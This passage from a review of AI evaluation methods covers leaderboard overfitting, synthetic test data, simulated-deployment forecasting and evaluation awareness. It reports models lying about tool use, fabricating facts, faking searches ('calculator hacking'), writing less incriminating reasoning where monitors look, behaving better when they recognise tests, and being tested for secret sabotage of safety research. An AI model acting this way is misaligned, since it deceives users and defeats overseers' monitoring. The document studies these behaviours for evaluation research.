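Organisers usually limit submissions and keep a second hidden set for the final result. A daily limit is weak protection in a long contest, as Whitehill's attack shows. A fresh set is stronger because developers have had no scores to help them learn it. When the contest Whitehill attacked was scored on a larger set, he dropped from 4th place to 225th. In a physics contest described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), a team that had tuned its model to the public leaderboard fell from 1st to 8th.

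Such cases may be unusual. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and final scores on Kaggle generally move together, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a 2019 analysis that found little evidence of large-scale overfitting there. A small test used for years is more at risk. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles since 2019. They responded by using separate hidden sets for interim and final scores in the next version.

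Developers can still benefit from what they have learned about a type of test item after evaluators retire the specific items. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a version of Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the test. The organisers concluded that models can now overfit even to a well-hidden test if the public and private puzzles are too similar, and they designed the third version of the test around interactive tasks.

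Limits on submissions also don't stop a company from testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Suppose a company tests 27 versions on 500 cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 3% by chance. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. Related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so in the paper's scenarios 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording every version tested and publishing the number alongside the score.

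### Should evaluators publish examples of failures?

Readers learn little about what went wrong from a failure rate of 2%. A transcript in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice is far more persuasive and helps the developer find and fix the fault, but it also discloses a test item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete questions and answers even before developers had trained them to follow instructions.

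The usual compromise is to publish part of the test and hide the rest. Readers can study failures on the public items, while the main score comes from the hidden ones. This works only if the two parts are equally difficult and the evaluator reports both scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores fell by 10–20% from public to private puzzles, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. Leaked items are not the only possible cause of a gap. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and attributes part of the difference to an unreliable API and the loss of some tools during the official run.

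Paraphrasing a failed test item hides its exact wording, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded items can still raise scores. It is safer to write a new prompt that exposes the same fault, confirm that the model fails on it, and publish that prompt instead. Rewording patient records isn't enough if an unusual combination of illnesses would still identify someone.

The evaluator could also show the full failures only to a regulator, who can check that they are real and serious. This suits hazardous material, but the public has to trust the regulator's judgement, and the developer still can't fix a specific fault unless someone describes it. For ordinary exam questions, the evaluator can wait until the test is retired and then publish the failures in full.

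## Do synthetic records and images reproduce the errors seen on real data?

A hospital that can't release its patient records may offer an evaluator artificial ones instead. The evaluator can copy and read these and publish the failures in full, without most of the restrictions of research environments, enclaves and output checks. But synthetic data are useful only if an AI system fails on them about as often, and in the same ways, as on real data. Several research groups have checked this by running the same systems on both. The system that did best on synthetic data was often also the best on real data, but the failure rates frequently differed, in some cases by a factor of two or more.

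### Ways of making synthetic data

The simplest way to make synthetic records is to sample from statistics fitted to the real data. The data holder can count how often each value occurs in each column of a table, then draw values for new records at random with the same frequencies. If 10% of the real patients have diabetes, so will about 10% of the synthetic ones. Drawing each column separately ignores the links between columns, so it can produce a newborn with dementia. A Bayesian network makes such errors less likely because it also records how some columns depend on others, such as how the chance of dementia rises with age.

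Generative models learn patterns from examples. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one program produces artificial records while another tries to tell them apart from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. A language model can reword a doctor's note.

Simulators follow rules a programmer wrote. A flight simulator, for example, can draw the view from a drone over an invented city. It needs no private records, so it can't leak any, but it covers only situations the programmer thought of.

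Image editors alter real photos, for example by adding debris to a picture of an empty road. The background stays realistic but may still be recognisable.

### Good training data can be poor test data

Developers make most synthetic data to train models, so the usual check is to train a model on the synthetic data and test it on real data. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of artificial medical text, calls this the most decisive evidence that such data are useful. An evaluator instead needs evidence that a model trained on real data gets the same score on synthetic test cases as on real ones.

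Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, measured how model performance changes when synthetic records replace real ones in training or in testing. The models predicted whether intensive-care patients would die, based on the first 24 hours of measurements such as heart rate. With one generator, using synthetic records changed the AUC by 0.003 in training and by 0.019 in testing.

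Their explanation is that generators tend to smooth the data, keeping the dominant patterns and averaging out rare ones. A model can adapt to smoother data during training but not afterward. A data holder's claim of "high utility" may therefore be weak evidence that the synthetic data make a valid test.

### Do artificial records protect real people?

It is tempting to assume that an artificial record can't expose anyone, because it belongs to nobody. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested this assumption with a game between an attacker and a data holder:

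1. The attacker picks a target, a person whose record they already know.
2. The data holder draws 999 other records and tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target's record or someone else's.
3. The data holder trains a generator on the 1,000 records and publishes 1,000 artificial ones.
4. The attacker guesses whether the target's record was in the original data.

The attacker first trains generators on similar data, with and without the target's record, and learns how that record changes the output. Correctly guessing that the record was in the dataset can itself harm the target, for example by revealing a disease that everyone in the dataset has.

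Using Texas hospital records and a census dataset, the researchers scored the protection from 0 (the attacker does as well as with the real data) to 1 (the attacker does no better than chance). People chosen at random scored close to 1. Of five unusual hospital patients, such as people with extremely high bills, four scored below 0.8 on average. One of the five had almost no protection when the artificial data came from CTGAN, a popular GAN for tables.

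Differentially private generators, which limit the influence of any one record, should prevent this. Stadler and colleagues tested two, and both initially failed to protect some patients because the software read details such as the largest bill directly from the private data. After the researchers fixed the software, most of the unusual patients had the promised protection.

A reply with the same main title, *Synthetic Data* (2024), argues that the attack overstated the risk because the datasets in the experiment contained no other outliers when the target was absent. The attacker may therefore have detected only that *somebody* had an enormous bill. This is a fair objection to the exact scores, but it doesn't show that the data are safe. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructs outliers' complete records from synthetic data that passed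 common privacy checks. Those checks measure how closely synthetic records resemble real ones, and they evidently miss other ways information can leak.

### Why protecting unusual people tends to remove failures

Stadler and colleagues also tested how much the privacy protection weakens predictions for unusual patients. They trained models to predict a hospital patient's risk of dying and measured how much one unusual patient's record improved predictions for a similar patient. In one case, including the record in the real data raised the chance of a correct prediction by 19 percentage points. When the models learned from differentially private synthetic data instead, the gain was only 2 points, an effect the researchers call "privacy through suppression".

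Because any one real record has limited influence, the artificial records can't reliably include a combination of illnesses that only one patient has.

AI systems often fail on patients with rare conditions, whom synthetic data can leave out. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients and it fails on 60 of them, or 0.6%. If 100 of the patients have a rare disease and account for 30 of the failures, the model fails on 30% of them and on about 0.3% of everyone else. A generator that leaves out the rare disease cuts the measured failure rate by about half, and the evaluator never learns that the model is dangerous for patients who have it.

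A private generator can preserve a group of 100 patients with a rare disease, because the group affects the data much more than a single patient does. But its designers have to know in advance that the disease matters and make the generator track it. Generators without formal privacy guarantees can also lose rare cases, because of the smoothing that Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

Synthetic records can get even simple averages wrong. The average accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the Texas data, but over $200,000 in synthetic records from a Bayesian network. This happened because the researchers had taken the range of possible charges from other data to avoid leaking information about the private records. Taking the range from the private records made the average far more accurate, but it left three of the five unusual patients with little protection, even when the generator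 was otherwise differentially private.

### Rates, rankings and kinds of error

A synthetic test can preserve three different things:

- The failure rate: a system that fails on 2% of real cases also fails on about 2% of synthetic ones.
- The ranking: the system that does best on real cases also does best on synthetic ones.
- The kinds of error: the system makes the same mistakes in similar proportions, for instance missing tumours more often than it raises false alarms.

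Synthetic data can match real data on the ranking of systems, their error rates or the kinds of error they make, but a match on one doesn't guarantee a match on another. If two systems fail on 2% and 4% of real cases but on 6% and 12% of synthetic ones, the ranking is right but both rates are three times too high. A hospital choosing between two products may need only the ranking. A regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough needs the error rate, and a developer trying to fix it needs to know what kinds of error it makes.

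### Drone images of road debris

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) checked all three with drone images. AI systems in their first case had to find debris on roads.

The researchers made 200 synthetic images by editing frames from real drone videos. They told Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, what debris to add and where. An AI model rejected blurred or implausible results, and a person reviewed the rest. An annotator then drew a box around each piece of debris, and someone else checked the boxes. The 76 real images were a separate collection. Both sets had about 5.5 pieces of debris per image.

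The main measure was the F1 score, 2T / (2T + A + M), where T is the number of pieces the system found, A the number of false alarms and M the number of pieces it missed. A perfect system scores 1. The table also shows the share of debris that each system missed, worked out from the number it found per image:

| System | F1: real | F1: synthetic | Missed: real | Missed: synthetic | False alarms per image: real | False alarms per image: synthetic |
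|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 38% | 39% | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 52% | 58% | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 63% | 64% | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 59% | 57% | 1.91 | 10.24 |

All four systems had lower F1 scores on the synthetic images than on the real ones, but their order stayed the same. To test whether the matching order was due to chance, the researchers redrew both sets of images at random 10,000 times. Gemini came first every time on both sets, but the other three scored too close together to rank reliably. When they cut the synthetic set to 76 images, Gemini still always came first, but the full order matched the order on the real images in only 71% of the draws.

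Almost all of the drop in F1 comes from false alarms. The synthetic images gave nearly the right figure for how much debris each system misses, within about six percentage points, but their figures for false alarms were 1.7 to 6.6 times too high. Perhaps the editing left marks that look like debris, although the study didn't test this. The accuracy of a synthetic test can therefore depend on which kind of failure the evaluator measures.

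### Drone images of traffic

In the second case, four detectors had to find eight kinds of road users, such as pedestrians, cars and motorbikes. The real test set was VisDrone, a public set of 1,610 drone images. The synthetic test set had 446 images of five situations: fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending. These images came from a different generator, and the researchers had no details of how it made them.

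The measure here was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects accurately without raising false alarms:

| Detector | Real score | Synthetic score | Real rank | Synthetic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

This time all four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images. Faster R-CNN, the best on the real images, came last on the synthetic ones, which reversed three of the six pairwise comparisons. A company that relied on the synthetic test would have bought RF-DETR instead.

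The models' scores on real data are within about two points of each other, and the researchers didn't calculate the uncertainty in these scores, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. On synthetic data, Faster R-CNN fell almost 13 points behind RF-DETR, a gap that is harder to dismiss as chance.

The two tests also show different scenes, so the synthetic images may not have caused the reversal. Zhi and colleagues compared the synthetic images with 194 real images of the same five situations. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. In the synthetic images of fishing, parking and water rescues, at most about 1% of objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real objects in the same situation. Small objects are usually harder to detect, so their scarcity may help explain the high scores, but the study didn't test this either.

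Zhi and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests should complement real ones, and that researchers have to show that they are valid for each task and set of models. A data holder could run several known models on both its private data and the synthetic version, then publish both sets of scores. The evaluator would then know how much the scores differ for those models, although a new kind of model might behave differently.

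### Rankings in face recognition

A much larger comparison suggests that synthetic tests can rank models well if they have been checked first. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones. They used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and −1 means the order is reversed.

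The two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real ones. The worst, ControlFace10k, had −0.52, so models that did well on it tended to do badly on real faces. SynMulti-PIE had a correlation of 0.03, no better than a random order. ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE were the only datasets in the comparison designed specifically for testing.

Realistic images did not guarantee a close match to results on real data. Images in the CemiFace dataset were closer to real photos than those in Vec2Face by a standard statistical measure, but CemiFace's correlation with the real-data results was only 0.65. The measure can still help rule out some datasets, because very unrealistic ones did consistently badly.

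Agreement was weaker at the strictest setting, which allows no false matches. The two best datasets had correlations of 0.79 and 0.77 at that setting. Each synthetic test used only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to measure the one-in-a-million false match rates that NIST reports. Some models had also trained on datasets later used as tests, including HyperFace and IDiff-Face, which could have distorted the rankings on those datasets.

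### Medical scans, records and notes

In medicine, the failure rate for a particular group of patients often matters most, but it is the hardest to measure because the group may be small. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, studied models that detect signs of COVID-19 in chest CT scans. They trained a diffusion model to generate scans for a given sex, age and diagnosis.

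The COVID-19 models classified 99.60% of the real images and 98.69% of the synthetic ones correctly, so their error rate was more than three times as high on the synthetic images (1.31% versus 0.40%). Part of the difference came from the threshold above which a model reports COVID-19. Choosing a better threshold using separate real images roughly halved the gap in F1. The researchers warn against using the synthetic images to choose the threshold, because that would hide the gap without making the test more valid.

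The researchers then asked whether synthetic scans could reveal which groups a model performs poorly on. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. A model with excellent overall accuracy had an average MCC of 0.78 across ten groups defined by sex and age, but only 0.17 in the worst group.

Both this study and the earlier one on intensive care used a large set of real data to establish the "true" score for each group. The researchers then tried to estimate that score in two ways, with a small real test and with a large synthetic one. The table shows the average error of each estimate, in AUC for the first four rows and in MCC for the last two:

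| Test | Error of small real test | Error of synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (eICU data): death | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Intensive care (eICU data): stay over three days | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC data): death | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC data): stay over three days | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| CT scans: groups with under 1,500 images in the small real test | 0.183 | 0.081 |
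| CT scans: groups with 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The intensive-care figures are for the best generator and are averages over 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The synthetic test was more accurate in 72% to 84% of the groups, depending on the dataset and task. For the CT scans, it helped where real images were scarce but made results worse elsewhere. Its ranking of the groups from best served to worst also matched the ranking from the large real set, while the small real test's ranking did not.

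These results probably overstate how well synthetic data reproduces the errors seen on real data. In the intensive-care study, the generator had trained on the same records used to calculate the true scores, and in the CT study it had trained on many of the scans used for that purpose. A hospital with only a small test set would have a much weaker generator, while one with a large test set could test the model on the real data and report the scores. The method is therefore most plausible when a data holder has plenty of data but can share only an artificial version. Neither study checked how well that version protects patients' privacy.

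A generator can also change the facts in medical notes. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used language models to rewrite on the order of a million notes from the MIMIC hospital records. The rewrites kept the main clinical information but lost fine details needed to assign diagnosis codes. Rewriting each note in smaller pieces preserved more detail but introduced more errors, because the model didn't have the whole context. The most common errors were misunderstandings of the clinical context, and others included confused dates, wrong measurements and invented claims.

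Such errors can bias a test in either direction. If the rewritten note omits a drug allergy but the label still lists it as something the model should notice, the test counts a failure that isn't the model's fault. If the note loses a detail that would have misled the model, the test misses a real failure.

### The case for small groups

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, make a bolder claim, that synthetic data can be *better* than real test data when a group is small. Their method trains a generator on the real test set, asks it for many artificial members of the group, and tests the model on those.

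Synthetic records can improve the estimate of a small group's failure rate because the generator learns from the whole test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 people, of whom only 20 are older Black people. One more failure among those 20 changes the group's failure rate by five percentage points. The generator can learn from all 1,000 people how, say, education relates to income, and use that to produce plausible records of other older Black people. The estimate from these records may be slightly biased, but it varies much less by chance.

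The researchers tested the method on five medical and financial datasets. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error in estimated accuracy fell from about 20 percentage points with the real test set to about 12 with the method. An error of 12 points is still too large for most safety claims.

The researchers also used synthetic data to predict how models trained on American cancer patients would perform in the UK. They gave the generator some basic facts about the British patients, such as their ages, and it filled in the rest from the American data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by an average of 0.023, compared with 0.258 for predictions based on the American test results. Ranking the models by their results on the synthetic data also gave the correct order.

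The first use assumes that patterns from the whole population also hold in the small group. If a model fails on older Black people because those patterns don't apply to them, the generator may leave the cause of the failure out of the synthetic records. The second use assumes that British and American patients with the same basic characteristics are otherwise alike, which could be false if doctors in the two countries record tumours differently.

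Van Breugel and colleagues show how uncertain an estimate is by training several generators and measuring how much their results differ. In their experiments, the resulting ranges contained the true value more often than the usual ranges for real data did. But all the generators are trained on the same small sample, so their results can agree and still be wrong. The researchers warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases.

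### Can synthetic data put a limit on the true failure rate?

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a single estimate. They divide all possible cases into regions, each centred on one labelled real case. A generator produces a large number of artificial cases, and an algorithm keeps those that give the highest lower limit on the true failure rate. The limit is

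true failure rate ≥ (√(F − d − B + D) − √D)²,

where F is the failure rate on the chosen synthetic cases and d is the average difference between the model's results on them and on the real cases in the same region. B and D allow for chance. D becomes tiny when there are many synthetic cases, so the limit is a little below F − d − B.

For example, the researchers tested eight models that predict whether a bank's customers will open a savings account. The true failure rates were between 9% and 12%. Estimates from ordinary synthetic data were about twice as high, between 18% and 24%. The new method gave lower bounds on the failure rates that were at most 2.6 percentage points below the true rates.

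The guarantee requires the generator to put the right share of cases in each region, and the researchers recommend having several hundred labelled real cases. In the main experiments, the generator had also trained on the large real dataset that defined the correct answer, and a further test suggests this can matter a lot. With a simpler generator trained on only a small dataset, ordinary synthetic data gave one model a failure rate of 35.5%, when the true rate was 10.5%. The new method gave a lower limit of 9.3%, just below the true rate.

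The formula also shows that the result still depends mostly on the real cases. The proof implies that F − d can never exceed the failure rate on the real cases when each region is weighted by its share of the synthetic cases. The synthetic data can therefore change how much each real case counts, but can't reveal failures that the real sample doesn't contain. B depends on the number of regions, so generating more synthetic cases doesn't reduce it. With 500 real cases and 80% confidence, B is at least 4 percentage points.

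That makes the close results on the bank data less impressive. A limit can come within a fraction of a point of the true rate only if the weighted real sample overstates the failure rate by about 4 points. The researchers deliberately used a skewed sample, in which 40% of customers opened an account, compared with 12% in the full data. With a representative sample of 500, the limit would typically be at least 4 points too low, making it useless for a system that fails 1% of the time.

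A lower limit on the failure rate can show that a system fails at least 9% of the time, which may be enough to reject it. Showing that a system is safe enough requires an upper limit, which Hoang Thanh and colleagues leave to future work. They haven't yet tried the method on images or text.

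## Do written tests and simulated users predict how often a chatbot fails in use?

Conversations with chatbots can be as private as hospital records, so most safety tests use prompts that someone has written, generated or picked for their difficulty. In some tests, a second language model plays the user. Such tests are good at showing that a chatbot can fail in a certain way, but much worse at showing how often it will do so in use.

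### What difficult prompts measure

A chatbot's failure rate in use depends on how often it encounters each kind of situation and how often it fails there. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a difficult request, and the chatbot fails on 20% of those. That makes 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. If the chatbot also fails in 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, that adds about 10 more. A test of only difficult requests would show a failure rate of 20% and miss the ordinary conversations where most failures occur.

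OpenAI publishes results on a set of "challenging prompts", real conversations in which its earlier models answered badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report released with a new model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI staff, give both figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.4:

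| Kind of disallowed answer | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

The ratio between the failure rates in tests and in use varies twentyfold, so an evaluator cannot convert one rate into the other. The model passed every test on non-violent crime but failed about 11 times per 100,000 replies in use. Sexual content was the most common of the five kinds of failure in use, although the model did far worse on the test prompts about violence and harassment.

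Choosing prompts that older models failed also tends to overstate how much the next model has improved. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the original failures were due to chance, and even the older models would do better on a second attempt.

Difficult prompts are still needed to test for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. So an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone plan an attack has to ask it for that help.

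### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to predict failure rates before release by running a new model on old conversations. The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
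3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have a grader, in this case the model GPT-5 Thinking, count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to these cases.

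The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### How good were the forecasts?

When deciding whether to release a model, it matters most whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

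The 13 larger changes are a small sample, and the two methods disagreed on only five of them. The simulation was right on all five, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32 if the methods were equally good. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0.0% on the challenging prompts. It is fair to count the prompts as wrong in those three cases, because a test that no model fails can't predict a change in either direction. The other two cases are weak evidence that the prompts give misleading results. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, about the same as guessing by coin toss.

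Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates for GPT-5.2, the model before it in the study. Anyone who simply assumed that nothing would change would have used the GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast. All figures are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from "no change" | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
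| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor, an increase that a forecast of "no change" could not predict. But across all 20 categories, the simulation didn't beat "no change" on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). The median forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

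That test gives common kinds of misbehaviour the most weight, so the result depends heavily on a few of them. If fabricated facts were left out, the simulation would have had the better average score. The simulation also had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

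The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, a perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as in use. The rates differed greatly for the categories with the worst forecasts. Out-of-date conversations caused much smaller errors, by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

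The main cause was therefore a difference between the software that ran the replay and the software that serves ChatGPT users. The researchers say they have since fixed this. An outside evaluator could easily make the same mistake, for instance by testing a chatbot through an API without the same tools as the public product.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour did better. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective search of simulated replies showed the method would have caught it before release. OpenAI knows of no other new kind from the period, so this one case is little evidence of how well the search would find others.

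### How much weight can the study bear?

OpenAI tested its own models on data that nobody else can see. It chose the categories, wrote the grader's instructions and ran both methods. Some features of the study make this less worrying. The researchers publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They replaced the forecasts in April after improving the simulation, but before looking at the real rates. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes that had made their method look better than it was.

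One result is weaker because it depends on the correction. On the nine categories where a comparison was possible, the corrected analysis favours the simulation over the challenging prompts for predicting rates (p = 0.047), but the original March forecasts gave p = 0.13. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result does not count as a confirmation.

The challenging prompts were also real conversations, picked because they had caused failures. The study doesn't test whether prompts invented by a person or a model predict real failure rates better or worse than these. Its evidence against purely synthetic prompts is indirect. They share the basic problem that writing them requires guessing how often each situation comes up.

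A more general weakness is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. Correcting for the grader's mistakes requires a sample that people have checked, as the next section explains.

OpenAI now uses the method for new releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and an increase in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI compares simulations of the new and old models so that errors in the simulation partly cancel out. But it tests every category at a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so about one in ten would appear to change even if none had. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because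 it had since changed the simulation. The main advantage of a forecast is that others can hold the developer to it, which they can't do if the method keeps changing.

### Replaying the work of agents

Conversations with a chatbot that only writes text are fairly easy to replay, but those with an agent, which can edit files or send messages, are much harder. The agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

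Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the result of each action. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulating model had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to outside services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

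OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of this type with more than 54,000 tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely on that reasoning, so part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitors no longer detect.

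### WildChat, a public stand-in

Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's recent user conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, could substitute for them. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of how often each model misbehaves were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical WildChat estimate would be around 4 or 24. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave less, which is not much better than chance.

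This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations that people had with much older models. It's enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, and an evaluator can use the same conversations to compare chatbots from different companies. But it's too low to show that a new version is 30% safer than the last. Some of the error is due to chance. A behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 could easily show up 4 to 17 times in a sample of this size.

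WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. It also contains little of the work that people now give to agents. Developers may have trained newer models on it, since anyone can download it.

Outsiders also rarely see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), so the effect of hiding the reasoning could be anything from negligible to substantial. It probably varies between kinds of misbehaviour. A grader needs only the final answer to detect that a chatbot claimed to have visited Paris, but it may need the reasoning to detect that the chatbot made up a fact on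 purpose.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A chatbot may behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

Suppose a model fails in 4% of the cases it classifies as real use and 1% of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies half of the test cases as possible tests, the measured failure rate is 2.5% instead of 4%. A test can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may be less careful when it classifies a case as having nothing at stake.

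Williams and colleagues measured awareness in several ways. In the simplest, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. In every group of ordinary tests, which included coding tasks, competition maths and alignment scenarios, it flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It flagged only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

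A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. The obvious clues to a test were exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py", and these would hardly change how a model solves a maths problem. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. They found such remarks in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

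Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested, but it only covers situations that users have already created. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute instead tried to make an invented situation convincing. They tested whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model directs the test by playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's actions.

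The ordinary version of Petri often produced implausible scenes, such as suspiciously convenient tools. The researchers rebuilt the test environment to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, down to its tools and the pattern of its requests. They then compared transcripts from the new environment with the institute's own real use of Claude Code. This let them separate two sources of suspicion:

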